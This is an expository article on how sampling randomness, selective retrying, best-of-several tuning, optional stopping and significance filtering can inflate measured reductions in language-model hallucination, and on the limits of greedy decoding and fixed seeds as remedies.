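# Sampling variance as a confound when measuring hallucination reduction in language models

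## What a hallucination rate measures and why it changes between runs

Large language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. To measure how often a model hallucinates, researchers ask it a list of questions and have a person or a second model grade each answer. The hallucination rate is the share of answers graded as false or unsupported. Researchers usually test a method for reducing hallucination by comparing the rates with and without it.

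A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly in one run and falsely in the next, even if nobody has changed the model. The hallucination rate for the whole list of questions changes with those answers.

### False claims and unsupported claims

A model's answer can be factually wrong or unsupported by the document it was given, and either error can easily occur without the other. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks who holds an office today, when the supplied passage names the previous holder. If the model copies that name, its answer matches the passage but is false, whereas the newer name would be true but unsupported by the passage. Summarisation tests count claims that go beyond the supplied text, while general knowledge tests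 count false claims. A method can therefore improve one count and worsen the other. For example, if the passage contains a wrong date, a model that relies more on the passage will repeat that date more often.

Researchers disagree about what else the word covers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. "I don't know" asserts nothing false, so a hallucination rate should count it as a graded answer but not as a hallucination.

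Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use "hallucination" much more narrowly, only for answers that change when someone rewords the question. They treat a stable wrong answer as simply incorrect. One compressed model in their tests answered that the largest planet is the sun under six different wordings. If it had given that answer under every wording, they would not call it a hallucination. Most graders would, and published hallucination rates use the graders' broader definition.

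### How chance enters an answer

Random word choice is only one cause of hallucination. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes into data, training and inference (the stage at which the model answers), and random word choice falls under inference. Some errors start much earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They argue that later training does not fix this because most tests give a point for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

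A model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and repeats the step.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" (a cancer drug). Under identical instructions, the model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect answer, KRAS G12D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has reached the last letter and gives C a probability of 0.7 and D a probability of 0.3. In the long run, three answers in ten will be false.

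Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. T = 1 leaves them as they were. T = 0.5 turns 0.7 and 0.3 into roughly 0.84 and 0.16, which nearly halves the chance of the false answer. As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes everything. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, always picks that token:

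next token = argmax over v of P(v | question, text so far)

Greedy decoding would get the Sotorasib question right every time. If the probabilities were instead 0.4 for C, the correct answer, and 0.6 for D, greedy decoding would get it wrong every time, while ordinary sampling would be right four times in ten. Changing the temperature changes the model's behaviour, which improves accuracy on some questions and reduces it on others.

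Computers produce "random" draws from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed on the same model should reproduce the same draws. Fixing the seed keeps one set of draws but doesn't show what other seeds would have produced. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that among the common ways to reduce the noise in a model's answers, only averaging over many answers and fixing the seed leave the expected score unchanged.

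### The probability behind each mark

A model with given settings has some probability p of hallucinating on a particular question. In the Sotorasib example, p is 0.3 at temperature 1, about 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and zero under greedy decoding.

The wording of the question is one of the settings. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that a correct answer that depends on the phrasing of the prompt should be labeled "randomness", since another phrasing might have produced an error. That is a fair worry for anyone who relies on the answer, but a reworded question has its own p, and resampling means generating a new answer to the same wording.

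A question can draw varied answers and still have a p near zero or one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, and got 3 July (or 7 March, if the month is read first), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, so all three answers would be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale. Across decoding settings, their Llama model produced identical text only 34% of the time, but the error labels agreed 85% of the time. The questions that change a hallucination rate from run to run are those with p well away from both zero and one.

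Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so a new seed may correct them. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that survive every rewording and every decoding setting they tried. Reporting the value of p makes the distinction clear without relying on the term.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the algebra. The score on question i is an expected value plus a random part that averages to zero. If a hallucination scores 1 and a clean answer 0, the expected value is simply p for that question:

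sᵢ = pᵢ + εᵢ

The random part has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when pᵢ is 0.5 and zero when pᵢ is 0 or 1. The hallucination rate is the average of the scores, and it estimates the average of the pᵢ. Miller also treats the questions as a sample from a larger population of questions that the test could have included, so the average pᵢ on one list estimates the average over that population. The hallucination rate is therefore subject to answer noise, because the model can answer the same question differently, and question noise, because the test could have used different questions.

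Most tests are run only once, so they record a single yes or no for each question and can't measure p, the probability that the model hallucinates on that question. Suppose one model has p = 0.5 on each of ten questions, and another always hallucinates on five of them and never on the rest. Both have an expected rate of 50%, but the first can produce anywhere from zero to ten hallucinations in a run, while the second always produces five. If the first also happens to produce five, the results of that run don't show which kind of model produced them.

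### Methods that act when the model answers

Inference-time mitigations change how a model answers without retraining it. Prompting changes the instructions, for instance by telling the model that it may say it does not know. Retrieval fetches documents, often by web search, and adds them to the prompt. Decoding methods adjust the token probabilities before sampling; DoLa, for example, favours tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. Steering changes the network's internal activations while it runs, typically by adding a vector that researchers have associated with true statements. In self-correction, the model checks and revises its own draft. The last group of methods samples several answers to the same question and keeps one.

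That last family needs a way to choose among the repeated answers. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that picking one at random is only as good as asking once, so any gain has to come from a vote or a judge. Self-correction has a related weakness, because the model checks its answer using the same memory that produced it. Huang reviews tests on reasoning tasks, which found that another attempt without outside feedback can preserve errors or introduce new ones. A method that lets the model revisit its answer also gives it more attempts than a single-pass baseline.

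### What the benchmarks contain and how graders mark them

The simplest benchmarks consist of short factual questions with one right answer each. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts the responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of this kind, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined 1%. A hallucination rate can therefore fall because a model answers more questions correctly or because it declines to answer more of them.

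The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its short-answer test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the original version, which was meant to reward abstention when a model lacks the knowledge. The net score runs from −100 to 100, with credit for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and no penalty for refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual denominator because it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals has a hallucination rate of 8% as a share of all graded answers, but 80% by Artificial Analysis' formula. Tom's Hardware confused the two measures in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon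 leads on the net score, but Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate, at 4% against Carbon's 11%.

Papers on mitigation methods rely on TruthfulQA, an older test whose questions invite common misconceptions. *TRACESTEER* (2026), a steering paper, still uses it as the main measure, in both its multiple-choice and open-ended forms. Two specially trained language models usually grade the open-ended answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness, and papers such as *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) multiply the two rates into one score. A combined score can mislead because it can rise while truthfulness falls. Huang reports that with DoLa on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the share of answers both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1% because informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. Truthfulness fell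 from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the hallucination rate, measured as the share of untruthful answers, rose from 37.5% to 43.6%.

Long answers need a finer unit, so FActScore and LongFact split them into single claims and check each against a knowledge source or search results. Counting claims rather than whole answers can change the measured reduction considerably. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, 12.7% of claims are incorrect for o3 and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a drop of about 65%. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim falls from 22.0% to 4.8%, a drop of about 78%. Resampling long answers is also hard to interpret, because two runs may not contain the same claims. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that a regenerated biography may turn from the subject's family to their profession.

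HalluHard, a benchmark that European researchers released in February 2026, tests long answers in conversations. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search reduced the rate of citations to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a smaller proportional drop.

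RAGTruth provides human annotations of unsupported passages in answers based on a supplied text. For images, POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and CHAIR measures the share of objects mentioned in a free-form caption that are not in the image. Shorter captions can lower the CHAIR score while omitting objects that are in the image.

Graders, whether human or automatic, also add noise. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran an automatic checker three times on the same material. Of the confirmed hallucinations the checker flagged at least once, it flagged only about 12% in all three runs.

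Kim and colleagues tested seven mitigation methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty, and measured the share of detected errors that each one corrected. The average was 29.5% where some rewording, instruction or decoding setting could already produce the right answer, and 3.9% where none could. This suggests that the methods mostly correct errors that do not occur on every run, which makes chance a larger concern when measuring their effect. However, the study sorted errors by changing prompts and settings, so it does not show how many in the first group would have come right on a plain second try. Some surely would have, and a before-and-after comparison counts those as corrections by the method even though they would have happened without it.

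## How resampling alone can look like a reduction

An unchanged model can appear to hallucinate less because of luck or selection. Luck is the ordinary variation between runs, which makes a second run look worse as often as better. Selection happens when the results influence which answers, settings or runs a researcher counts. It biases the comparison in one direction, usually toward an apparent reduction, because that is what researchers are usually looking for.

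A hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions illustrates how large these effects can be. The model hallucinates with probability p = 0.05 on each of 100 easy questions, p = 0.5 on each of 60 uncertain ones and p = 0.9 on each of 40 hard ones. On average it produces 5 + 30 + 36 = 71 hallucinations per run, a true hallucination rate of 35.5%.

### Two runs of the same model

Each question adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the hallucination count:

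variance = 100 × 0.0475 + 60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.09 = 4.75 + 15 + 3.6 = 23.35

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, 4.8 hallucinations, or 2.4 percentage points on 200 questions. The uncertain questions make up 30% of the benchmark but account for nearly two-thirds of the variance.

A before-and-after test compares two runs, and the number of hallucinations varies in both. The two variances add up to 46.7, so the difference between the runs has a standard deviation of 6.8 hallucinations, or 3.4 percentage points. Both runs use the same questions, so all of this variation is answer noise.

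About one re-run in seven will have at least 8 fewer hallucinations than the run before it. A drop from 71 to 63, for example, lowers the rate from 35.5% to 31.5%, which a paper could describe as an 11% relative reduction. An increase of 8 or more is equally likely.

If the model instead always hallucinated on 30 of the 60 uncertain questions and never on the other 30, the true rate would still be 35.5%. But the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 2.0 points, and only about one re-run in thirty would show a drop of 8 or more.

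Results in real tests vary by a similar amount. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) ran evaluations with three seeds and found that results varied by ±1.3 points between them. According to Sun, this was as large as the biggest improvement from any method that alters the model's choice of tokens.

A researcher who decides on two runs in advance and reports whatever they show will sometimes report a false reduction and equally often a false increase. These errors average out over many reports, but not if the researcher chooses what to report after seeing the results.

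### Retrying only the answers that failed

Suppose a researcher runs the benchmark once, collects the questions that produced hallucinations, and tries a new method only on those. This saves money, and the other answers don't seem to need fixing. If the method has no effect, the researcher has only resampled the failures.

Many of them will come out clean. A question has probability p of failing the first time and probability p of failing again, so it adds p² to the expected number of repeated hallucinations. The expected hallucination rate on the retry is:

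Σp² / Σp = (0.25 + 15 + 32.4) / 71 = 47.65 / 71 = 67%

Among questions with a hallucinated baseline answer, the hallucination rate falls from 100% to 67% with no intervention. The correction rate, which is the share of hallucinated baseline answers that become clean, is therefore 33%. Most of the corrections come from the uncertain questions. The few easy questions that failed nearly all failed by chance, and 95% of them are answered cleanly on the second try.

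Re-running the clean answers would change some of them too. On average, about 23 of the 129 clean answers would become hallucinations, a breakage rate of 18%. The expected number of breakages equals the expected number of corrections, because both are the sum of p(1 − p) over all prompts, where p is the probability that the model hallucinates on a given prompt. Re-running the whole benchmark therefore leaves the expected hallucination rate at 35.5%. If the researcher re-runs only the failures, no breakages offset the 23 or so corrections, and the expected rate for the whole benchmark falls to 23.8%.

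Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, describe it as a "treatment effect without the intervention". It appears whenever someone picks a group for its extreme first measurement and then measures the group again. A medical statistics paper with the same main title, also from 2005, adds that the effect is more noticeable when the measurements contain more error. The same thing happens outside language models. When Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, re-ran an unchanged robot controller on one task, 43.2% of its earlier failures became successes and 36.8% of its earlier successes became failures.

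The result of a whole run can also be extreme by chance. Suppose the example model happens to score 40% one month, and the alarmed team adds an instruction to the prompt. The expected score on the next run is 35.5% even if the instruction does nothing. If the first run had scored 31%, the team would probably have left the prompt alone, and nobody would have recorded the rise that followed.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) measured how much plain retrying can achieve on programming tasks. A small code model passed 56.6% of 378 tasks on its first attempt and could then retry its failures up to eight times. When it received its failed program and the test output, the pass rate rose to 68.8%, which looked like a gain of 12.2 points from the feedback. When it received only the original prompt again, the pass rate rose to 74.9%. The gain therefore came from retrying, and the feedback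 made the retries less effective. For the largest of the three models in the main experiment, the difference between feedback and plain retrying was not significant.

Plain retrying can really improve model-written code, because tests can find the failures while the model is in use. In a hallucination trial, the grader often finds the failures with an answer key that no user has. Without the key, a system needs a detector to decide which answers to replace, since replacing them at random doesn't help.

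### Keeping the best of several settings

Most mitigation methods have settings to choose, such as the wording of an instruction or the strength of a steering vector. A researcher may try several settings on the test questions and report the one with the lowest hallucination rate.

Suppose none of seven settings changes any p. Their measured rates still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The lowest of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard deviations below the mean, so the best setting will appear to reduce the hallucination rate by about 3.3 points. Ignoring ties, at least one setting will beat the baseline about seven times in eight, because each of the eight runs, including the baseline, is equally likely to have the lowest rate.

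The bias grows slowly with the number of settings. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as 1.03 for four settings and 1.77 for sixteen, or 2.5 and 4.3 points on the example benchmark. These figures assume that the random errors in the settings' measured rates are independent. If the settings share most of their error, for example because they use the same seeds and give mostly the same answers, their rates move together and the bias is smaller.

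Sun tried seven settings of the decoding method DoLa and reported the best, which scored 1 point below greedy decoding on 100 questions. Picking the best setting favoured DoLa, so it cannot explain the poor result. If the best setting had scored 3 points above greedy decoding, chance alone could have explained the lead.

Repeated rounds of selection can make the problem worse. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each round, the model wrote four candidates, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on a separate set of 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

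Most of the rewrites after the first were harmful, and a keep-if-better rule sometimes accepts a harmful change. Hu and Tang calculate that when the rule accepts a change that is truly one standard error worse than what it replaces, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. (The standard error here is the standard deviation of the measured difference.) On the example benchmark, a setting that raises the hallucination rate by 3.4 points would still beat the baseline in about one comparison in six. In those comparisons, it would appear to lower the rate by 1.8 points on average.

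The same bias affects public leaderboards, where the top score is the highest among many models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, they estimated that the scores of the two models tied for first were 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, including 7 times by less than 0.9 points.

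Xu and colleagues also checked for the bias directly by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks. Their statistical correction removed most of the bias, reducing the difference to 0.73 points.

A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and measuring it on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, split the questions this way many times and average the results. They point out that the winning setting's score on the tuning questions doesn't measure what most users want to know, which is how well the tuning procedure's choice will do on new questions. In their experiments, estimating performance on new questions sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than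 the default.

### Reporting only significant results

Statistical tests guard against some false claims, but publishing only the results that pass creates a different bias. By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. On the example benchmark, the standard error with one answer per question is 3.4 points, so the threshold is 1.96 × 3.4 = 6.7 points. Any reduction that passes must therefore measure at least 6.7 points, even if the true reduction is much smaller.

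Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a magnitude error and measure it with an exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio depends on the test's power, or its chance of detecting the effect. The table applies their method to the example benchmark.

| True reduction | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
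|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points | 10% | 8.3 points | 3.7 |
| 3.4 points | 17% | 8.5 points | 2.5 |
| 6.8 points | about 50% | 9.5 points | 1.4 |
| 9.6 points | 80% | 10.7 points | 1.12 |

The average published estimate hardly depends on the true reduction. A method that lowers the rate by 2.2 points and one that lowers it by 6.8 points would both have published reductions of 8 or 9 points on average. A method with no effect would reach significance in 5% of trials. Half of those would show an increase and half a reduction, with the false reductions averaging 8.0 points.

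Gelman and Carlin's example has almost the same standard error, 3.3 points. A survey study had reported that 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. Earlier research on the sex ratio suggested that any true difference was probably well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from a study of that size would exaggerate the difference about eightfold on average and point in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

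That calculation needs an outside estimate of the true effect, and a sceptic can make almost any result look exaggerated by assuming a small enough one. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the ratio is a poor tool for designing studies or interpreting their results, and recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size. This is the smallest observed difference that would be significant, which is 6.7 points in the example. Calculating it doesn't require guessing the true effect, and it is more practical for a reader of a single paper. If a reported reduction is barely above the critical effect size and the true effect is probably small, the reported figure is likely to be too high.

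Small trials can produce large estimates even if nobody filters the results. In Sun's study, the gain from having a model critique its own answers was 12.0 points on 100 questions and 3.1 points on the full 817.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A researcher can also produce an apparent reduction by choosing when to stop. Suppose someone compares a useless method with the baseline and keeps rerunning both until the method shows at least 8 fewer hallucinations. Each attempt succeeds about one time in seven, so the chance of success within five attempts is slightly better than even. If the paper describes only the last attempt, readers can't tell that there were others.

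Random variation is easier to mistake for a reduction when a researcher checks the results as they come in. The researcher might test for significance after the first 50 questions, again after 100, and stop as soon as the result is significant. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so repeated testing raises the overall chance of getting one. Statisticians call this practice optional stopping.

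*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated repeated testing with 200 tosses of a fair coin. An ordinary test for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses gave a false positive in 16.5% of the simulations. Checking more often raises the false positive rate. In *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which simulated comparisons between game-playing agents with no true difference, stopping at the first favourable look produced a false claim 61% of the time. Half of those claims came within the first 59 hands. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes earlier simulations by Kruschke in which the false positive rate of repeated ordinary testing climbed towards 100%.

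Researchers who want to check their results early can use anytime-valid tests, which require stronger evidence at each look so that the overall false positive rate stays within its limit. One such test had a false positive rate of 3.1% in the coin simulation. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked simulated survey results after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, and the false positive rate of its anytime-valid test stayed below 5% throughout. But some versions are only approximate, and one of the two in *AV-AIVAT* gave false positives in 10.4% of the simulations.

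### What more samples can and cannot fix

The most obvious way to reduce answer noise is to collect more answers. Miller shows that if the model answers each question K times and the researcher averages the marks, the variance from answer noise falls to 1/K of what it is with one answer. The table compares one answer per question with ten on the example benchmark.

| | One answer | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|
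| Standard deviation of the difference between two runs | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Average gain from the best of seven useless settings | 3.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Average size of a significant result for a useless method | 8.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Chance that a useless method reaches significance | 5% | 5% |
| Share of failed answers that come out clean on a plain retry | 33% | 33% |

The last row assumes that the researcher picks the failures from a single baseline run and retries each one ten times. The extra retries measure the 33% more precisely but don't reduce it, whereas more baseline answers do. If the researcher keeps only the questions on which the model hallucinated in three runs out of three, the expected rate on a fourth run is 82%, so 18% of the answers still come out clean. The researcher can remove the bias completely by comparing against new baseline answers to the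 chosen questions, because these have the same expected hallucination rate as answers from a method that has no effect.

Sampling more answers per question also doesn't remove all the bias from picking the best of several settings if the settings really do change the model's behaviour. Suppose one prompt lowers p on some questions and raises it on others, with no overall effect across all the questions the benchmark could have included. It may still do well on these particular 200. Ten answers per question would then measure more precisely an advantage that would disappear on a different set. Adding questions reduces this bias, but slowly. Xu and colleagues show that when several models are equally good, the excess in the top score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

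With optional stopping, the false positive rate rises as data accumulates if the researcher tests after each new batch. Larger batches don't solve the problem, because the rate depends mainly on the number and spacing of the tests.

New questions remove the selection bias, but the new measurement is still noisy. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions they had not used for selection. The average bias disappeared, but individual estimates of the gain were still wrong by about 6 points.

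## Removing the randomness: greedy decoding and fixed seeds

Luck and selection can create an apparent reduction in hallucination only because the model's answers vary from run to run. The most direct remedy is to remove that variation, either by using greedy decoding (temperature zero) or by sampling with a fixed seed.

There are strong reasons to use greedy decoding. On the example benchmark of 200 questions, the difference between two sampled runs of an unchanged model has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which would fall to zero if greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable. A plain retry would then correct none of the failed answers, instead of 33%, and seven settings that don't change the token probabilities would all score the same. The researcher needs only one answer per question, and anyone with the same model can check the result.

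Greedy decoding is also a tougher baseline. A method that only makes the model's choices less random can look better than a sampled baseline, which may explain part of the gains reported for contrastive decoding methods such as DoLa. Developers also often set the temperature at or near zero for short factual answers, so a greedy test resembles how the model is used in products.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

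Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 from 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

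Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical results every time. It therefore ruled out a common explanation for varying answers at temperature zero, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

The main cause is the changing size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. The low-level arithmetic routines, called kernels, split long sums differently for different batch sizes. Someone who sends the same question twice can therefore get slightly different token probabilities because other people were using the server. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, and according to *DiFR* (2025), which part is used can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

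These numerical differences are tiny, and usually the most probable token stays the same. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. If the two candidates for the last letter of the Sotorasib answer had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, greedy decoding would pick the same one each time, but at 0.5001 and 0.4999 it might not. A near-tie outside the fact itself, such as in the opening word, can also lead to a different answer. Longer answers contain more chances for a near-tie.

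*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the blog post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that repeated runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions. Many of these may have stated the same facts in different words, so the number of changed grades could be much smaller. However, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that batch size, numerical precision, and the number and type of GPUs all affected the accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

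Engineers can fix the batch problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs with these kernels were identical to the last bit. The first version slowed the model by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead, which generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes any part that fails. Its overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs repeatable answers.

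Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only if the model, the software and the type of hardware also stay the same. A researcher who runs an open-weight model can keep these fixed, but a customer of a commercial API usually can't. Some APIs don't offer greedy decoding. OpenAI's, for instance, rejects a temperature setting when the user sets the reasoning effort.

The model behind an API may also change without notice. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, re-ran seven models on a hardware-design test eight days after the first run, with a higher limit on output length. One model rose from fifth place to first. The higher limit probably helped, but the API model names did not refer to fixed versions, and Bhadra had also changed part of the scoring software, so comparing the two runs could not isolate the effect of the limit.

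### Identical settings, different results

Language models that use tools over many steps have further sources of variation. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) tested a simulated user that inspects a web application after a coding model has failed a task, then gives the model feedback for a second attempt. The simulated user takes no part in the first attempt, so the researchers compared first attempts from runs with and without it as a natural control. Both runs used MiniMax M2.7 at temperature zero. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one run passed and the other failed. With GLM-5, the results differed on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

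Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to the tools rather than to the choice of tokens. For example, if a development server starts slowly in one run, the model gets an error and takes different actions. Commands may also time out, and the computer may list files in a different order.

However, the simulated user's feedback can change the results of first attempts at later tasks, so the 11.5% does not measure chance alone. Each project is a chain of 20 tasks, and the test skips the rest of the chain once the model fails a task twice. If feedback helps the model pass an early task on its second attempt, the model can attempt later tasks that it would otherwise never have reached.

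Twenty projects allow a cleaner comparison because the simulated user was switched off in both runs. The share of tasks passed within two attempts fell from 34.5% to 31.2% overall. It fell from 38% to 17% on the five full-stack projects, which combine browser and server code, but rose from 45% to 60% on three miscellaneous projects. Someone who saw only one of these groups could easily have attributed the change to the simulated user, even though it was off both times.

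A test with short factual questions should vary much less, because it has no servers to start and no chain of tasks. But a retrieval method that searches the live web can receive different pages in each run, even with greedy decoding.

### What greedy decoding measures

Greedy decoding changes what the test measures, even when it is perfectly repeatable. Miller advises researchers not to lower the temperature to reduce noise unless they want to study the model at that temperature. His two worked examples use true-or-false questions that the model answers in a single token. A right answer scores 1, so the expected score on a question is the probability of a right answer.

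In the first case, the expected scores at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding always gives the more probable answer, so it rounds every score below one-half down to 0 and every score above one-half up to 1. The average score stays at 1/2, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

In the second case, the expected scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Three-quarters of that range lies above one-half, so the average score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The variance between questions increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The table also lists the answer noise and the total for a single run.

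| | Case 1, sampled | Case 1, greedy | Case 2, sampled | Case 2, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Variance between questions | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Variance from answer noise | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total variance per question | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

In the first case, greedy decoding removes all the answer noise but adds the same amount of question noise, so one greedy run is no better than one sampled run for estimating how the model would do on new questions. Greedy decoding also leaves less room to reduce the variance, because repeated answers reduce only answer noise. With six sampled answers per question, the total variance would fall to 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9.

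Wang found a similar trade-off in real comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise came from the answers, and at 0.2 most came from the questions, but the total was about the same.

The second case matters more for claims about hallucination. The share of wrong answers falls from 1/3 to 1/4, a drop of more than 8 percentage points, even though the model's knowledge has not improved. If the baseline uses sampling and the new method uses greedy decoding, that drop will look like an effect of the method.

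Using greedy decoding on both sides avoids this problem, but the rounding can still distort the effect of a method. Suppose each question on the example benchmark has one right and one wrong single-token answer. A method that lowers p, the probability of hallucinating, from 0.9 to 0.6 on the 40 hard questions would prevent an average of 12 hallucinations per sampled run, a reduction of 6 points. The greedy rate would not change, because the wrong answer would still be more probable. A method that lowers p from 0.51 to 0.49 on the 60 uncertain questions would reduce the sampled rate by only 0.6 points but the greedy rate by 30 points.

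Real benchmarks rarely have so many questions where the right and wrong answers are almost equally likely, but the example shows why a repeatable result can still be partly luck. A reworded instruction with no useful effect may switch some of these near-tied questions to the right answer and others to the wrong one. Greedy decoding will reproduce the resulting gain or loss every time the same questions are used.

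With longer answers, greedy decoding doesn't reliably choose the more probable answer. Suppose a model can begin a correct answer in two ways, each with probability 0.3, and a false answer in one way, with probability 0.4. Sampling gives a correct answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always begins the false one.

These objections don't apply if the product itself uses greedy decoding, because its users then experience the greedy rate. But if the product samples, a greedy test measures a different system from the one people use. A researcher who cares only about a fixed list of questions can ignore question noise.

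For single-token answers, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the right token as the score. This removes the answer noise without rounding, so the variance in the first case stays at 1/12. It takes as little compute as greedy decoding, but it needs access to the token probabilities and doesn't work if the model reasons in text before answering.

### Why a shared seed stops helping

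Fixing the seed leaves the expected hallucination rate unchanged but can help isolate the effect of a small change. To draw a token, software can lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one on which a random number falls. In the Sotorasib example, the correct letter C covers 0 to 0.7 and the incorrect D covers the rest, so a random number of 0.72 gives D. If a mitigation raises the probability of C to 0.75, the same number gives C, and the mitigation caused the change in the answer.

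This works only while the two texts match. If a new instruction makes the model begin with two extra words, the deciding letter comes later and depends on a different random number. From that point, the two runs are not much more alike than runs with different seeds. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model.

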